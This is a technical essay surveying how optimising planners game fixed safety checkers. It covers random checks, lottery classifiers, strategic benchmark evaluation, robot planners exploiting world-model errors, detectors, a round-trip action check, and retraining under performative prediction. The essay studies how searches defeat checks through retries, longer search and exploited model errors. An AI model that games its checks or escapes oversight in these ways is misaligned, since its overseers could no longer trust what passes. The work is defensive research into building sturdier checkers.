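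The penalty might be to end the task, pass it to a person or withdraw a permission. It deters only a planner whose choices respond to it, for example because the developer lowers its reward for each rejection during training. The designer has to limit the number of tries instead when the planner is searching blindly. Penalties also fall on honest mistakes. Soteria's planner repairs its draft after a rejection, and a heavy penalty for each rejection could discourage it from submitting safe plans that it is unsure about.

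### Airport patrols

The choice between two tests is a small example of a Stackelberg security game. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the general form in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*. A defender commits to a random way of allocating limited resources to protect a set of targets. The attacker sees the odds and chooses one target. Each side's payoff depends on which target is chosen and whether the defender has covered it, so the model can already include a penalty for an attacker who is caught.

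Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using such a game in August 2007. They couldn't cover everything, and adversaries can observe and exploit patterns in selective patrols (Pita, Jain and colleagues, *Deployed ARMOR protection*). The program, ARMOR, randomises the checkpoints on roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009, *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*). It allows for uncertainty about what kind of attacker the police face, and officers can override its schedule.

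The Federal Air Marshals and the Coast Guard have used similar systems. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the games have saved the American government over $100 million. The Transportation Security Administration also tested a system called GUARDS inside airports, according to An and Tambe. The survey *Stackelberg Security Games* (2018) describes the deployments as among the most successful applications of game theory. Milind Tambe, who helped build these systems, co-wrote all these accounts.

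The deployments show that security staff can run a randomised schedule in practice. They provide less evidence about whether the schedules deter attackers, because attacks on airports are too rare to compare rates before and after. An airport attacker also probably gets only one try and goes to prison if caught. A planner facing a random check can keep trying without penalty unless the designer limits its attempts or penalises it when it is caught.

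### Accepting borderline plans by lottery

A checker can also randomise its verdict. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study classifiers that accept each input with some probability. In one example, half the subjects deserve acceptance and have feature 2. The other half don't deserve it and have feature 1, but can change it to 2 with effort equal to half the value of acceptance. Any fixed rule treats both groups alike and is 50% accurate. A rule that always accepts feature 2 and accepts feature 1 half the time is 75% accurate, because the better chance of acceptance is worth only as much as the effort of changing, so nobody has a reason to change.

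The same idea applies to the worked example. With $k=0.25$, each added point costs the planner an eighth of the value of acceptance. If the chance of acceptance rises by an eighth per point, from zero at a score of 1 to certainty at 9, the planner gains nothing by adding points. The error is then 20%, compared with 30% for the best threshold. The table shows the results for other values of $k$, each using the steepest slope that leaves the planner no reason to alter its plans.

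| Cost per point, $k$ | Error with best published threshold | Error with lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 25% |

The lottery is less accurate than the threshold when gaming costs are high, but its error grows steadily as $k$ falls, while the threshold's accuracy collapses suddenly. The lottery also gives honest planners no reason to alter their plans. Braverman and Garg measure efficiency as accuracy minus the average cost to deserving subjects of passing. With $k=1$, the lottery has an efficiency of 95%, compared with 90% for the threshold of 7, which makes safe plans between 5 and 7 add points. Braverman and Garg prove that at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to change, provided that a direct change never costs more than the same change made in steps and that looking less deserving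 costs nothing.

The institution has to stick to the lottery, but it is tempted to ignore the draw, because once nobody alters their features, the plain threshold would classify everyone correctly. Braverman and Garg prove that any lottery more accurate than every fixed rule creates this kind of temptation. A fixed checker may stick to the lottery more reliably than a university, because its code follows the odds every time. The engineers who run it could still weaken the lottery by rerunning plans that lost the draw but look safe to them.

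Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the features instead. If the checker sees each plan's score only after a random error of up to 4 points up or down, a fixed threshold of 5 gives the same chances as the lottery for $k=0.25$. The designer has no reason to depart from that threshold, because it is the most accurate one for the noisy scores.

A lottery is as vulnerable to retries as a random choice of test. With $k=0.25$, an unsafe plan that scores 4 has a 37.5% chance of passing on each try and a 90% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Some openly unsafe plans will also pass at random, which is tolerable for spam or small refunds but not for actions that nobody can undo.

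### When to reveal the draw

Keeping the random choice of check secret can hurt planners that are trying to comply. Suppose one version of a check accepts only plans in format A and another only plans in format B, and the planner can write its safe plans in either format. If the planner knows which version is running, as it would if the checker always used the same one, all its safe plans pass. If it has to guess, half of them fail.

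For this reason, *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* concentrates on learners that reveal each draw. It uses the same kind of graph as Ahmadi and colleagues. If the learner hides the draw, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. A randomised method that reveals the draw keeps expected regret to the order of $\sqrt{T\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of candidate rules, which is the same rate as when nobody games.

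Randomness helps less when one of the candidate rules makes no mistakes. In short runs, a randomised learner can make fewer mistakes than the known upper limits for deterministic learners. In long runs, the minimum number of mistakes that Ahmadi and colleagues proved for deterministic learners applies to every learner, up to a constant factor. The benefit lasts for a number of rounds proportional to the square of the number of changes open to a subject, so it would last much longer for a designer whose planner has 200 possible rewrites than for one whose planner has ten.

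The method sometimes accepts everyone for a round to learn the subjects' true features, since nobody then has a reason to alter them. For a plan checker, this would mean occasionally accepting any plan, which is safe only if those plans run in a sandbox and the planner doesn't know it.

In the example of the privacy and spending tests, a safe plan passes both, so hiding which test is drawn does not hurt honest planners. If the tests made conflicting demands on safe plans, the designer would have to weigh the harm to honest planners against the gaming that secrecy prevents.

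### Proposals for overseeing AI

Kim and colleagues propose using security games in three parts of AI development. Auditors could choose at random which pieces of human feedback to check before training, evaluators could divide limited reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law, and companies could decide which models to trust with which tasks. The paper offers no theorems or experiments. The opponents in these games are mainly people who corrupt data or attack a model, or the worst possible failure, so applying the proposal to a planner that games its checker would extend it.

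They acknowledge that the payoffs would be hard to estimate. In the two-test example, the designer needs to know that the gaps are worth 3 and 1. If overspending is really worth 3 instead of 1, a designer who runs the privacy test 75% of the time concedes 2.25. That is worse than the 1.5 conceded at even odds, but better than the 3 conceded by always running the privacy test. They also point out that AI tasks, unlike airport terminals, don't form a short list of targets.

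Kim and colleagues assume that attackers can see the defender's strategy. They defend this assumption as cautious because a policy that withstands an informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one. This is right for false acceptances in a zero-sum game. But the lender in Ghalme and colleagues' study also prepared for fully informed applicants, and it made more mistakes when applicants knew less, because deserving applicants guessed its rule wrong. A designer who wants to accept safe plans as well as reject unsafe ones can't treat full information as the worst case.

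Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, do prove results, about benchmarks for AI models. An evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer trains a model to score as well as possible. They prove that no published fixed benchmark can guarantee the best model for society if it leaves out some of those tasks. They then consider an evaluator that scores the model on one task drawn at random from a private set. The developer's best response is to train for every task that it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The loss to society is then at most

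$$4B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi)$$

where $B$ is the largest difference between two models' scores on any task, $\mu$ is how much each task matters to society, $\tilde\pi$ is the developer's belief about what the evaluator will test, and TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any set of tasks. Since the loss can never exceed $B$, the bound says nothing once TV reaches a quarter.

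The guarantee therefore depends on what the developer believes about the evaluator's private set, whatever the set contains. An evaluator with narrow tests does well if the developer thinks they are broad, but this belief weakens as the evaluator reveals its tasks. If the developer starts with the right belief and sees $k$ tasks in each of $t$ rounds, out of $|F|$ tasks in total, Truong and colleagues bound the loss by $4B\,kt/(kt+|F|)$. With 400 tasks, the bound becomes uninformative once the developer has seen 134 of them, which takes 34 rounds at four tasks a round. Showing fewer tasks per round reveals the set more slowly but makes each score noisier.

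This upper limit doesn't prove that the loss grows, but the loss did grow in a simulation based on 48 AI systems' answers to a large set of test questions. It grew faster when the evaluator showed more tasks per round. When the simulated evaluator kept adding tasks it had been missing, the loss rose at first and then fell. No developer trained a real model against these benchmarks. The result also assumes that training for a task always brings real improvement on it, so it doesn't cover a planner that fakes a pass.

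Leakage does less damage to the random choice between the privacy and spending tests, because the planner can know both tests and the exact odds and still gain only 0.75 from a single try. Truong and colleagues' evaluator, by contrast, depends on the developer not knowing which tasks are missing. They restore the evaluator's position by letting it correct its tests over time. A fixed checker can't do this, so its designer should choose tests and odds that would still work if the planner knew all of them.

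## Robot planners that find errors in a frozen world model

Most of the planners discussed so far are hypothetical, and most of the subjects who gamed a classifier responded to costs that researchers made up. Robotics experiments have measured something closer to a plan checker. A robot's planner proposes sequences of actions, a learned world model predicts the outcome of each, and the robot runs the sequence with the best predicted outcome. If the developer freezes the model before planning starts, the planner searches against a fixed checker. Running the chosen plan then shows whether the prediction was right.

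### A guarantee that covers every plan

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits how far a wrong model can mislead a planner. In the lemma's setting, the planner takes an action at each step, the world moves to a new state, and the plan earns a reward between 0 and 1. The plan's return is the sum of these rewards, with each step counting $g$ times as much as the one before. If this discount factor $g$ is 0.99, the maximum return is $1+0.99+0.99^2+\cdots=100$, which a plan reaches by earning 1 at every step.

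Suppose the model's probabilities for what happens next are never more than $e$ away from the true ones, for any state, any action and any set of outcomes. In the version of the lemma given by Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, the true return $J$ and the predicted return $\hat J$ of every plan then satisfy

$$|J-\hat J|\le C\cdot\frac{e}{(1-g)^2}$$

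where $C$ is a constant. With $e=0.001$ and $g=0.99$, the fraction is 10, out of a maximum return of 100. The $1-g$ is squared because roughly the next $1/(1-g)$ steps matter, the model can go wrong at any of them, and one mistake can spoil all the rewards that follow.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual proof overcounts, because a prediction that has already gone completely wrong can't get any worse. The chance that the prediction still matches the world after $t$ steps is at least $(1-e)^t$. In the worst case, the plan keeps earning 1 per step in one of them and earns nothing after the split in the other. If the model has the rewards right, the gap between the two returns is therefore at most

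$$\frac{1}{1-g}-\frac{1}{1-g(1-e)}$$

Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches this limit exactly. In a similar case, a model predicts that a machine will run forever and earn 1 at every step, but the real machine has a 0.1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step. The predicted return is 100, and the true return is about 91. The table compares the two bounds for $g=0.99$.

| Largest error, $e$ | Older bound on the gap | Lobel and Parr's bound |
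|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

Because the bound covers every plan, it holds however long the planner searches. With $e=0.001$, the model might overestimate the plan it scores highest by up to 9 and underestimate the best plan by up to 9, so the chosen plan is at most 18 worse than the best one.

A safety check often has to rule out a single bad event, and the lemma's guarantee against such an event weakens as plans get longer. If the model assigns zero probability to a plan reaching an unsafe state within $T$ steps, the same reasoning shows only that the real probability is at most $1-(1-e)^T$. With $e=0.001$, this bound is 2.5% for a plan of 25 steps and 63% for a plan of 1,000.

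### When the error is small only on average

Developers can rarely show that a model's error is small everywhere. Rajeswaran and colleagues point out that this would require data from every part of the state space, including all the ways a walking robot might fall over. Developers can, however, measure the model's average error on recorded actions.

An average error of 0.001 could mean an error of 0.001 on every action, or no error on 999 recorded actions in 1,000 and an error of 1 on the last. Suppose one in 1,000 of a warehouse robot's recorded trips goes down a wet ramp, and the model predicts that the robot will cross it safely when it will slip. If the ramp is the shortest route, a planner seeking the fastest delivery will use it every time. The error for that plan is 1, and the lemma allows any gap up to the maximum. If the records included no trips down the ramp, the error there wouldn't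 count towards the average at all.

Search also makes the model's optimistic errors more harmful than its pessimistic ones. The planner loses some time when it avoids a good route that the model wrongly predicts will fail, but it chooses a bad route when the model wrongly predicts success.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma for average error. It adds a second term, which grows with the difference between the planner's choices and those of whoever collected the data. If $d$ is the largest difference in any state, measured by KL divergence (which is zero for identical behaviour), this term is

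$$\frac{2\sqrt2}{(1-g)^2}\sqrt{d}$$

With $g=0.99$, the bound exceeds the maximum return of 100 once $d$ is above about 0.0000125. If the data collector chose evenly among ten actions and the planner always picks one of them, $d$ is 2.3. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for a planner whose choices differ meaningfully from the data collector's. The model may still be accurate about that planner's plans, but the average error doesn't show whether it is.

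To deal with planners that exploit errors in a world model, Rajeswaran and colleagues retrain the model on whatever the current planner does. A designer can't do this with a frozen checker.

### Searching longer and getting worse plans

Researchers have reported since at least 2018 that planners and agents exploit the errors of learned simulators. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, described this as a frequent problem and reduced it by penalising plans that looked unlike the recorded ones.

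In the preprint *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often planners find such errors in three released world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. Each model turns a camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how a block of five actions will change it. The planner receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions that minimize the predicted cost, which is the distance between the predicted final state and the goal's latent state.

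The main planner was the cross-entropy method. It draws 300 random sequences of 25 actions, uses the model to predict the cost of each, and keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted costs. It then draws 300 new sequences from a distribution fitted to those 30. After 30 rounds, it has scored 9,000 sequences without running any of them, and it returns the average of the final distribution.

After every round, Tian and colleagues ran the planner's current plan in the simulator from the starting position and recorded whether it reached the goal. In the Wall task, the agent has to get through a door between two rooms. On 148 Wall problems, with DINO-WM as the model, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, success with LeWM fell from 68% to 64% by round 30. On TwoRoom,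 another task with a door, it fell from 80% to 77%. Across the three tasks, the search cut the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200.

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when run. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a classifier. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of its final plans that fail, counting only problems that it solved in at least one round. On Wall, the planner solved 122 of the 148 problems in at least one round, and its final plans failed on 64 of those 122, a rate of 52%.

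They measured the rate for 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Some of these used a second planner, MPPI, which weights all its candidates by score instead of keeping only the best. The rate was between 14% and 68% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six. The seven with higher rates included both planners and all three models.

The adversarial rate probably overstates the damage somewhat. A problem counts as solved if any one of 30 plans reaches the goal, so a planner whose plans barely succeed or barely fail would lose some problems by chance. The gap between the groups is also small, since the planner with a 14% rate lost 15 of 104 problems and the one with an 8% rate lost 15 of 178. But chance doesn't explain the losses on Wall, where Tian and colleagues found the error that the plans were exploiting.

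### The error behind the Wall plans

In the data used to train DINO-WM on Wall, the agent moves two units in the images for each unit of action, but only one unit in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent. The planner therefore chose actions that were too large. The model predicted that these actions would reach the goal, but they carried the agent to the wrong place.

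The model's error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because that data contained the same wrong positions. Collecting more data with the same fault would not have helped. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and success rose from 39% to 82%. The same amount of fine-tuning on the original positions reached only 42% success on a set of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the correction.

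They also showed how the search came to select for this error. After 10 rounds, they ran 50 candidates and found that, on average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to the true cost. After 20 rounds, only 44% did. In the earlier bell-curve example, the real share stays at half however long the planner searches. On Wall, that share shrank as the search went on, which is the more serious failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

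Exploited errors don't explain every failure. On TwoRoom, the final plans failed 47 of 200 problems, but the planner had never solved 35 of these in any round. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) gives a different explanation for failures on that task, based on a reproduction of LeWM. The model's predictions were good over the planning horizon, but the planner scored each plan by its distance from the goal in the model's latent space. Beyond about 120 units of real distance, this score improved as the agent moved further away. In a plan checker, this would be a fault in the specification, not the world model. Singh worked alone, and the result covers one small task.

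A planner can also fail because the checker doesn't look far enough ahead. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that used the real simulator, and so had no model error, looked five steps ahead. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was 20 steps away. A predictor 81 times larger predicted better but didn't extend the range. A safety check that looks five steps ahead would similarly miss harm at the sixth step, however accurate its model.

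### Trying to spot the bad plans

A designer could keep the planner and add a detector for suspicious plans. Tian and colleagues tested several detectors on the problems that the planner had solved in an earlier round. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector looks at | Wall | Cube |
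|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other tests for unusual predictions | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the range in the training data | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The detectors that use the prediction do badly because the planner has already optimised that prediction to look like success. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted end as close to the training data as a real picture is, and on Cube 95% did. In the terms of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, such a detector adds no new signal, because the trick that lowers the predicted cost also satisfies the detector.

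Another option is to limit every action to the range in the training data. On Wall, this cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised success from 39% to 52%. On TwoRoom, it cut the rate from 7% to 1%, but success fell from 77% to 70% because the limit also ruled out good plans. On Cube, only 3% of the actions had been outside the range, and the rate stayed at 16%. The failing plans used ordinary actions in a combination that the model mispredicted, so no limit on single actions could exclude them.

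### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues compare a plan's actions with the actions needed to move from each state the model predicts to the next. They call this the round-trip check.

1. Before planning, they train a small network on real recorded pictures. Given the latent states at the start and end of a block of five actions, it estimates the sum of those actions. Training takes 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube.
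2. For each candidate plan, the frozen world model predicts the state after each of the five blocks.
3. The network reads each pair of neighbouring predicted states and estimates the total action between them.
4. The check compares each estimate with the total that the plan actually contains, and averages the squared differences over the blocks.
5. It adds a multiple of this average to the plan's predicted cost, and the planner keeps the candidates with the lowest combined cost.

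In symbols, with $H$ blocks, $g_\phi$ for the network, $\hat z_t$ for the predicted states and $s(a_t)$ for the sum of the actions in block $t$, the penalty and the combined cost are

$$r(a)=\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\lVert g_\phi(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\big\rVert^2,\qquad \tilde c(a)=\hat c(a)+\beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a)$$

Here $\hat c$ is the predicted cost, and $\sigma$, the standard deviation over the current candidates, puts the two costs on the same scale. The researchers chose $\beta$ from four values using about 50 separate problems per task.

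The check estimates the sum of the actions because the two states don't determine the separate actions. An agent that goes two steps right and then one step up ends in the same place as one that goes up first. On TwoRoom, a network that estimated the sum explained 96% of its variation, while one that estimated the separate actions did no better than guessing their average. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) had already used the comparison with separate actions as a penalty, which raised LeWM's success rate from 76% to 88% on a task with a two-jointed robot arm. When Tian and colleagues tried that version on Wall, the success rate rose from 39% to 64%, compared with 76% when they summed the actions.

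The penalty only has to make the best adversarial plan score worse than the best genuine one. It works if the mismatch between the adversarial plan and its predicted states is large enough to cancel the advantage the model mistakenly gives that plan. On Wall, the adversarial plans specify larger movements than their predicted states support.

The table shows the final plan's success rates without and with the check. For MPPI, the adversarial rate is an average over its candidates, while the success rates are for the single candidate it runs.

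| Model, task and planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall, cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher, cross-entropy | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube, MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube, cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, cross-entropy | 14% | 71% | 75% |
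| LeWM, PushT, cross-entropy | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, cross-entropy | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT, cross-entropy | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT, cross-entropy | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze, cross-entropy | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check raised success in all seven combinations with a high adversarial rate, and the gain was statistically significant in five. It added only 0.2% to the planning time on Wall and 3.1% on Cube. On Wall it did nearly as well as correcting the training data, without requiring anyone to know that the data was wrong. It also beat stopping the search at the best round (56%) and penalizing disagreement among five versions of the model (61%).

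In five of the six combinations with a low rate, success was lower with the check. Tian and colleagues recommend not using it with those planners. Like a raised threshold in strategic classification, the check harms plans that were already good, so it is worthwhile only if enough plans are bad.

These gains are for plans that the robot runs from start to finish without looking again. If the robot can stop and replan from where it is, it recovers from many bad plans. The released procedure for Wall does this and also stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse. With two plans per problem, the check raised success there only from 88% to 89%. On Cube the check still helped, raising success from 70% to 81%. A checker that guards irreversible actions is closer to the setting without replanning.

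### Whether longer search would defeat the check

The planner minimises a cost that includes the penalty, so it already searches for plans that satisfy the check. More search could therefore find plans that pass the check and still fail. Tian and colleagues ran the cross-entropy planner with more candidates per round and with more rounds. Each cell shows the success rate without the check, then with it.

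| Search | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 candidates, 30 rounds | 39%, 76% | 64%, 79% | 77%, 81% |
| 900 candidates, 30 rounds | 45%, 78% | 59%, 78% | 76%, 85% |
| 300 candidates, 60 rounds | 28%, 65% | 64%, 82% | 75%, 80% |

Doubling the rounds on Wall cut success by 11 percentage points both with and without the check, though the planner still did far better with it. On Cube and TwoRoom, success with the check held steady. Tripling the candidates per round did no clear harm to the checked planner on any task, although it meant more candidates in total than doubling the rounds. On Wall at least, the damage seems to come much more from letting the search build on earlier scores than from trying more plans at once. If this carried over to other planners, limiting the rounds of feedback would protect a checker more than limiting the number of plans it sees.

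Running the same method for sixty rounds is still a mild attack. Tian and colleagues don't report a search designed to beat the check, and they note that researchers have bypassed many detectors of adversarial images with attacks designed to do so. The check could be harder to beat than those detectors, since a plan has to agree with its own actions as well as look realistic, but the experiments here don't show whether it is.

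The check also has a limit that more search would expose rather than fix. It compares the plan with the model's prediction but never tests that prediction against the world. Suppose the model leaves out a wall and predicts that the agent will walk straight through. The predicted movement matches the planned one, so the network would probably read back the right total and the plan would pass. Similarly, reading back the purchasing agent's split order would give two orders to two suppliers, as planned, although one firm owns both names.

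Singh's results raise doubts about the round-trip network, which reads the actions. Singh trained a replacement planning cost on real pictures and then applied it to predicted states. With the weights that LeWM's developers released, the replacement succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler linear cost, because the predicted states had drifted away from the replacement's training data. The round-trip network is also trained on real pictures and applied to predicted states, so it might become unreliable if the model's predictions drift further.

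*ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when developers train a world model to make actions easy to read from its own predictions. On Cube, the error in reading actions from predicted states fell by about 70%, but a reader trained on those predictions did much worse on real states. The model had in effect learned to encode actions in its predictions in a way that real states don't. Success rose only from 74% to 78%, while training the model to make actions readable from real transitions raised it to 84%. This isn't a direct objection to the round-trip network, which learns from real pictures, but it suggests that training a world model to score well on a check like the round-trip one could make the score meaningless.

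Seo and colleagues add that the method needs two neighbouring observations to reveal the action between them. They reveal it less reliably if the planner can't see everything or if something else is changing the world. A software agent that shares a database with other users often works under such conditions.

### A follower with no aims and no gaming cost

This arrangement roughly fits Hardt and colleagues' model, with the frozen world model as the leader and the planner as the follower. Each extra round brings the planner closer to a best response.

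The incentives are quite different, because the robot's planner gains nothing when the robot fails and nobody designed it to deceive the model. The designer wants the robot to reach the goal, and the planner minimises a number, as the designer asked. This is the blind search described at the start, and the Wall result shows that it can lose half of its solved problems without any conflict of interest.

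The planner also has no original input to preserve, so its only gaming cost is computation. Six of the thirteen combinations still lost at most 8% of their solved problems, and two lost none, even though no threshold helped in the earlier worked example once the cost per point fell to 0.2. The worked example assumes that a planner can raise any unsafe plan to any score at a high enough cost, but in the robot tasks a bad plan can get a low predicted cost only if the model has a suitable error. The models in the lower group probably had few such errors that the search could reach.

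A stricter threshold could therefore do harm here that it can't do in Hardt and colleagues' model, where an applicant has to start closer to a higher score to reach it. Suppose a checker on Wall accepted any plan with a predicted cost below some limit, and the planner searched until it had one. If the designer lowered the limit, the planner would need more rounds to get under it, and after the 11th round its plans succeed less often. The planner may only have to find a larger error in the world model to reach the lower predicted cost.

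The adversarial rates in these experiments show that false acceptances can increase with search even when the checker's test error looks normal. They are not estimates of how often a safety gate would accept an unsafe plan, because the robot runs whatever plan the search returns, with no yes-or-no decision. A planner that stops at the first plan that passes is less likely to find the checker's errors than one that keeps searching for the best score. The plans also contain only 25 actions, and a failed plan misses the goal without necessarily doing harm.

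Training can take the place of search in finding a world model's errors. *WoVR* (2026) and *HaWMPO* (2026) deal with robot controllers that learn by trial and error inside a world model. *WoVR* describes a case in which the model predicts a successful grasp but the real robot misses. *HaWMPO* warns that such errors can teach the controller to exploit the model's biases instead of learning actions that work. A controller trained this way may need almost no search when it runs, so capping its attempts then would not stop it from exploiting errors it learned about in training.

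A checker's designer could copy the test that found these failures by letting the planner search for longer and longer against the frozen checker, running the plan from each stage in a sandbox, and counting the tasks that an earlier plan completed safely but a later one didn't. Tian and colleagues say that about 50 problems are enough for a first run. They had a separate set of problems for ten combinations, and on those the test sorted the planners into the same two groups. The test needs a sandbox more accurate than the checker's own world model, because an error that both share would make bad plans look successful in each.

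## Retraining the checker after each response

A designer who finds plans that pass the checker but fail in a sandbox can add them to the training data and retrain. The planner then searches against the new checker and may find new errors in it, in which case the designer has to retrain again. Whether this cycle ends, and whether the final checker is good, depends on how strongly the planner reacts to each change.

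### Models that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The model was accurate on the old data, but using it produces different data.

They write $D(\theta)$ for the data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on an example $z$, repeated retraining follows the rule

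$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\ \ell(z;\theta)$$

Each new model is the best fit to the data generated in response to the previous model. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data generated in response to it returns the same model.

Strategic classification is a special case in which the subjects' best responses determine $D(\theta)$. In Hardt and colleagues' model, the best classifier to publish is the one with the lowest loss on the data that it causes itself. A stable classifier only needs a lower loss than other classifiers on the data that the stable classifier caused, regardless of how subjects would have responded to the others, so the two can differ.

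### A correction that chases the planner

In Perdomo and colleagues' example of retraining, the model uses a single number to predict a quantity whose average is 1 plus $e$ times the last prediction. For a plan checker, the prediction could be a correction that the designer subtracts from every plan's score to cancel the planner's padding. Suppose the planner pads by 1 point when there is no correction, and by another $e$ points for each point of correction. After each round, the designer sets the correction to the average padding in that round.

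| Round | Correction if $e=0.5$ | Correction if $e=1$ | Correction if $e=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 3 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 1.875 | 4 | 8.125 |

With $e=0.5$, the correction approaches 2, halving its distance from 2 each round. A correction of 2 is stable because the planner then pads by $1+0.5\times2=2$. With $e=1$, no stable correction exists. With $e=1.5$, a correction of $-2$ would be stable, but retraining moves any other starting correction further away from it.

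So $e$ measures how much the planner changes its plans when the designer changes the checker, and it depends on the gaming cost. In a credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, changing a feature by $d$ costs an applicant $d^2/(2e)$. The applicant's best response is to change each feature by $e$ times the classifier's weight on it, so halving the cost of every change doubles $e$. If a planner only has to reach a threshold, and the cost of doing so is well below the value of acceptance, it adds one point whenever the designer raises the threshold by one. Here $e=1$, and the designer has to keep raising the threshold until padding costs the planner more than acceptance is worth.

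The designer could make the corrections settle by penalising large ones. With $e=1.5$ and a penalty equal to the square of the correction, the best choice each round is half the average padding, and the corrections approach 2. The planner then pads by 4 points, so the checker still misses half of the padding after it settles.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions.

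- The data must not react too strongly. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the data they cause may differ by at most $e$ times that distance. They measure the difference between two sets of data by the least movement that would turn one into the other.
- The loss must be smooth, so that a small change in the data or the parameters changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta$ times as much.
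- The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount $\gamma$.

Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $e\beta/\gamma$, so retraining converges if

$$e<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

For the squared error in the padding example, $\beta$ equals $\gamma$ and the condition is $e<1$, which agrees with the table.

Perdomo and colleagues also give a counterexample for each condition, showing that retraining can fail to converge without it. For instance, when the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can alternate between two extremes forever, however weakly the data react. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any condition fails. This matters for learned checkers because a neural network's loss is not generally convex in its parameters.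 *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) uses repeated retraining to look for stable networks, and treats the data as depending on the network's predictions instead of its parameters.

The condition may be stricter than necessary in practice. Perdomo and colleagues simulated 18,357 loan applicants who could alter three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining converged in a few rounds when $e$ was small and diverged when it was large. A variant that took one small step per round also converged for small $e$, although none of the values of $e$ they tried met that variant's theoretical condition.

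With limited data, the theorem's limit on the strength of the reaction is halved, and the required sample grows very quickly with the number of features. For ten features, halving the tolerated distance from the stable model multiplies the sample by about $2^{10}$, or 1,024. A checker that reads whole plans uses far more than ten features, so this guarantee is probably of little practical use.

The assumption that fits a planner worst is that $D$ never changes, so using the same checker at two different times must produce the same data. But a planner that remembers its tricks gets better at gaming. If practice raises $e$ from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.9, the stable correction in the padding example rises from 2 to 5 and then to 10. Retraining also converges more slowly, taking about seven rounds to halve the remaining distance at $e=0.9$.

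### Retraining can stop at a poor checker

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between any stable model and the best one is at most proportional to $e/\gamma$ if the loss is strongly convex and never changes too steeply with the data. A simple threshold check doesn't meet these conditions, so retraining it can stop well short of the best threshold.

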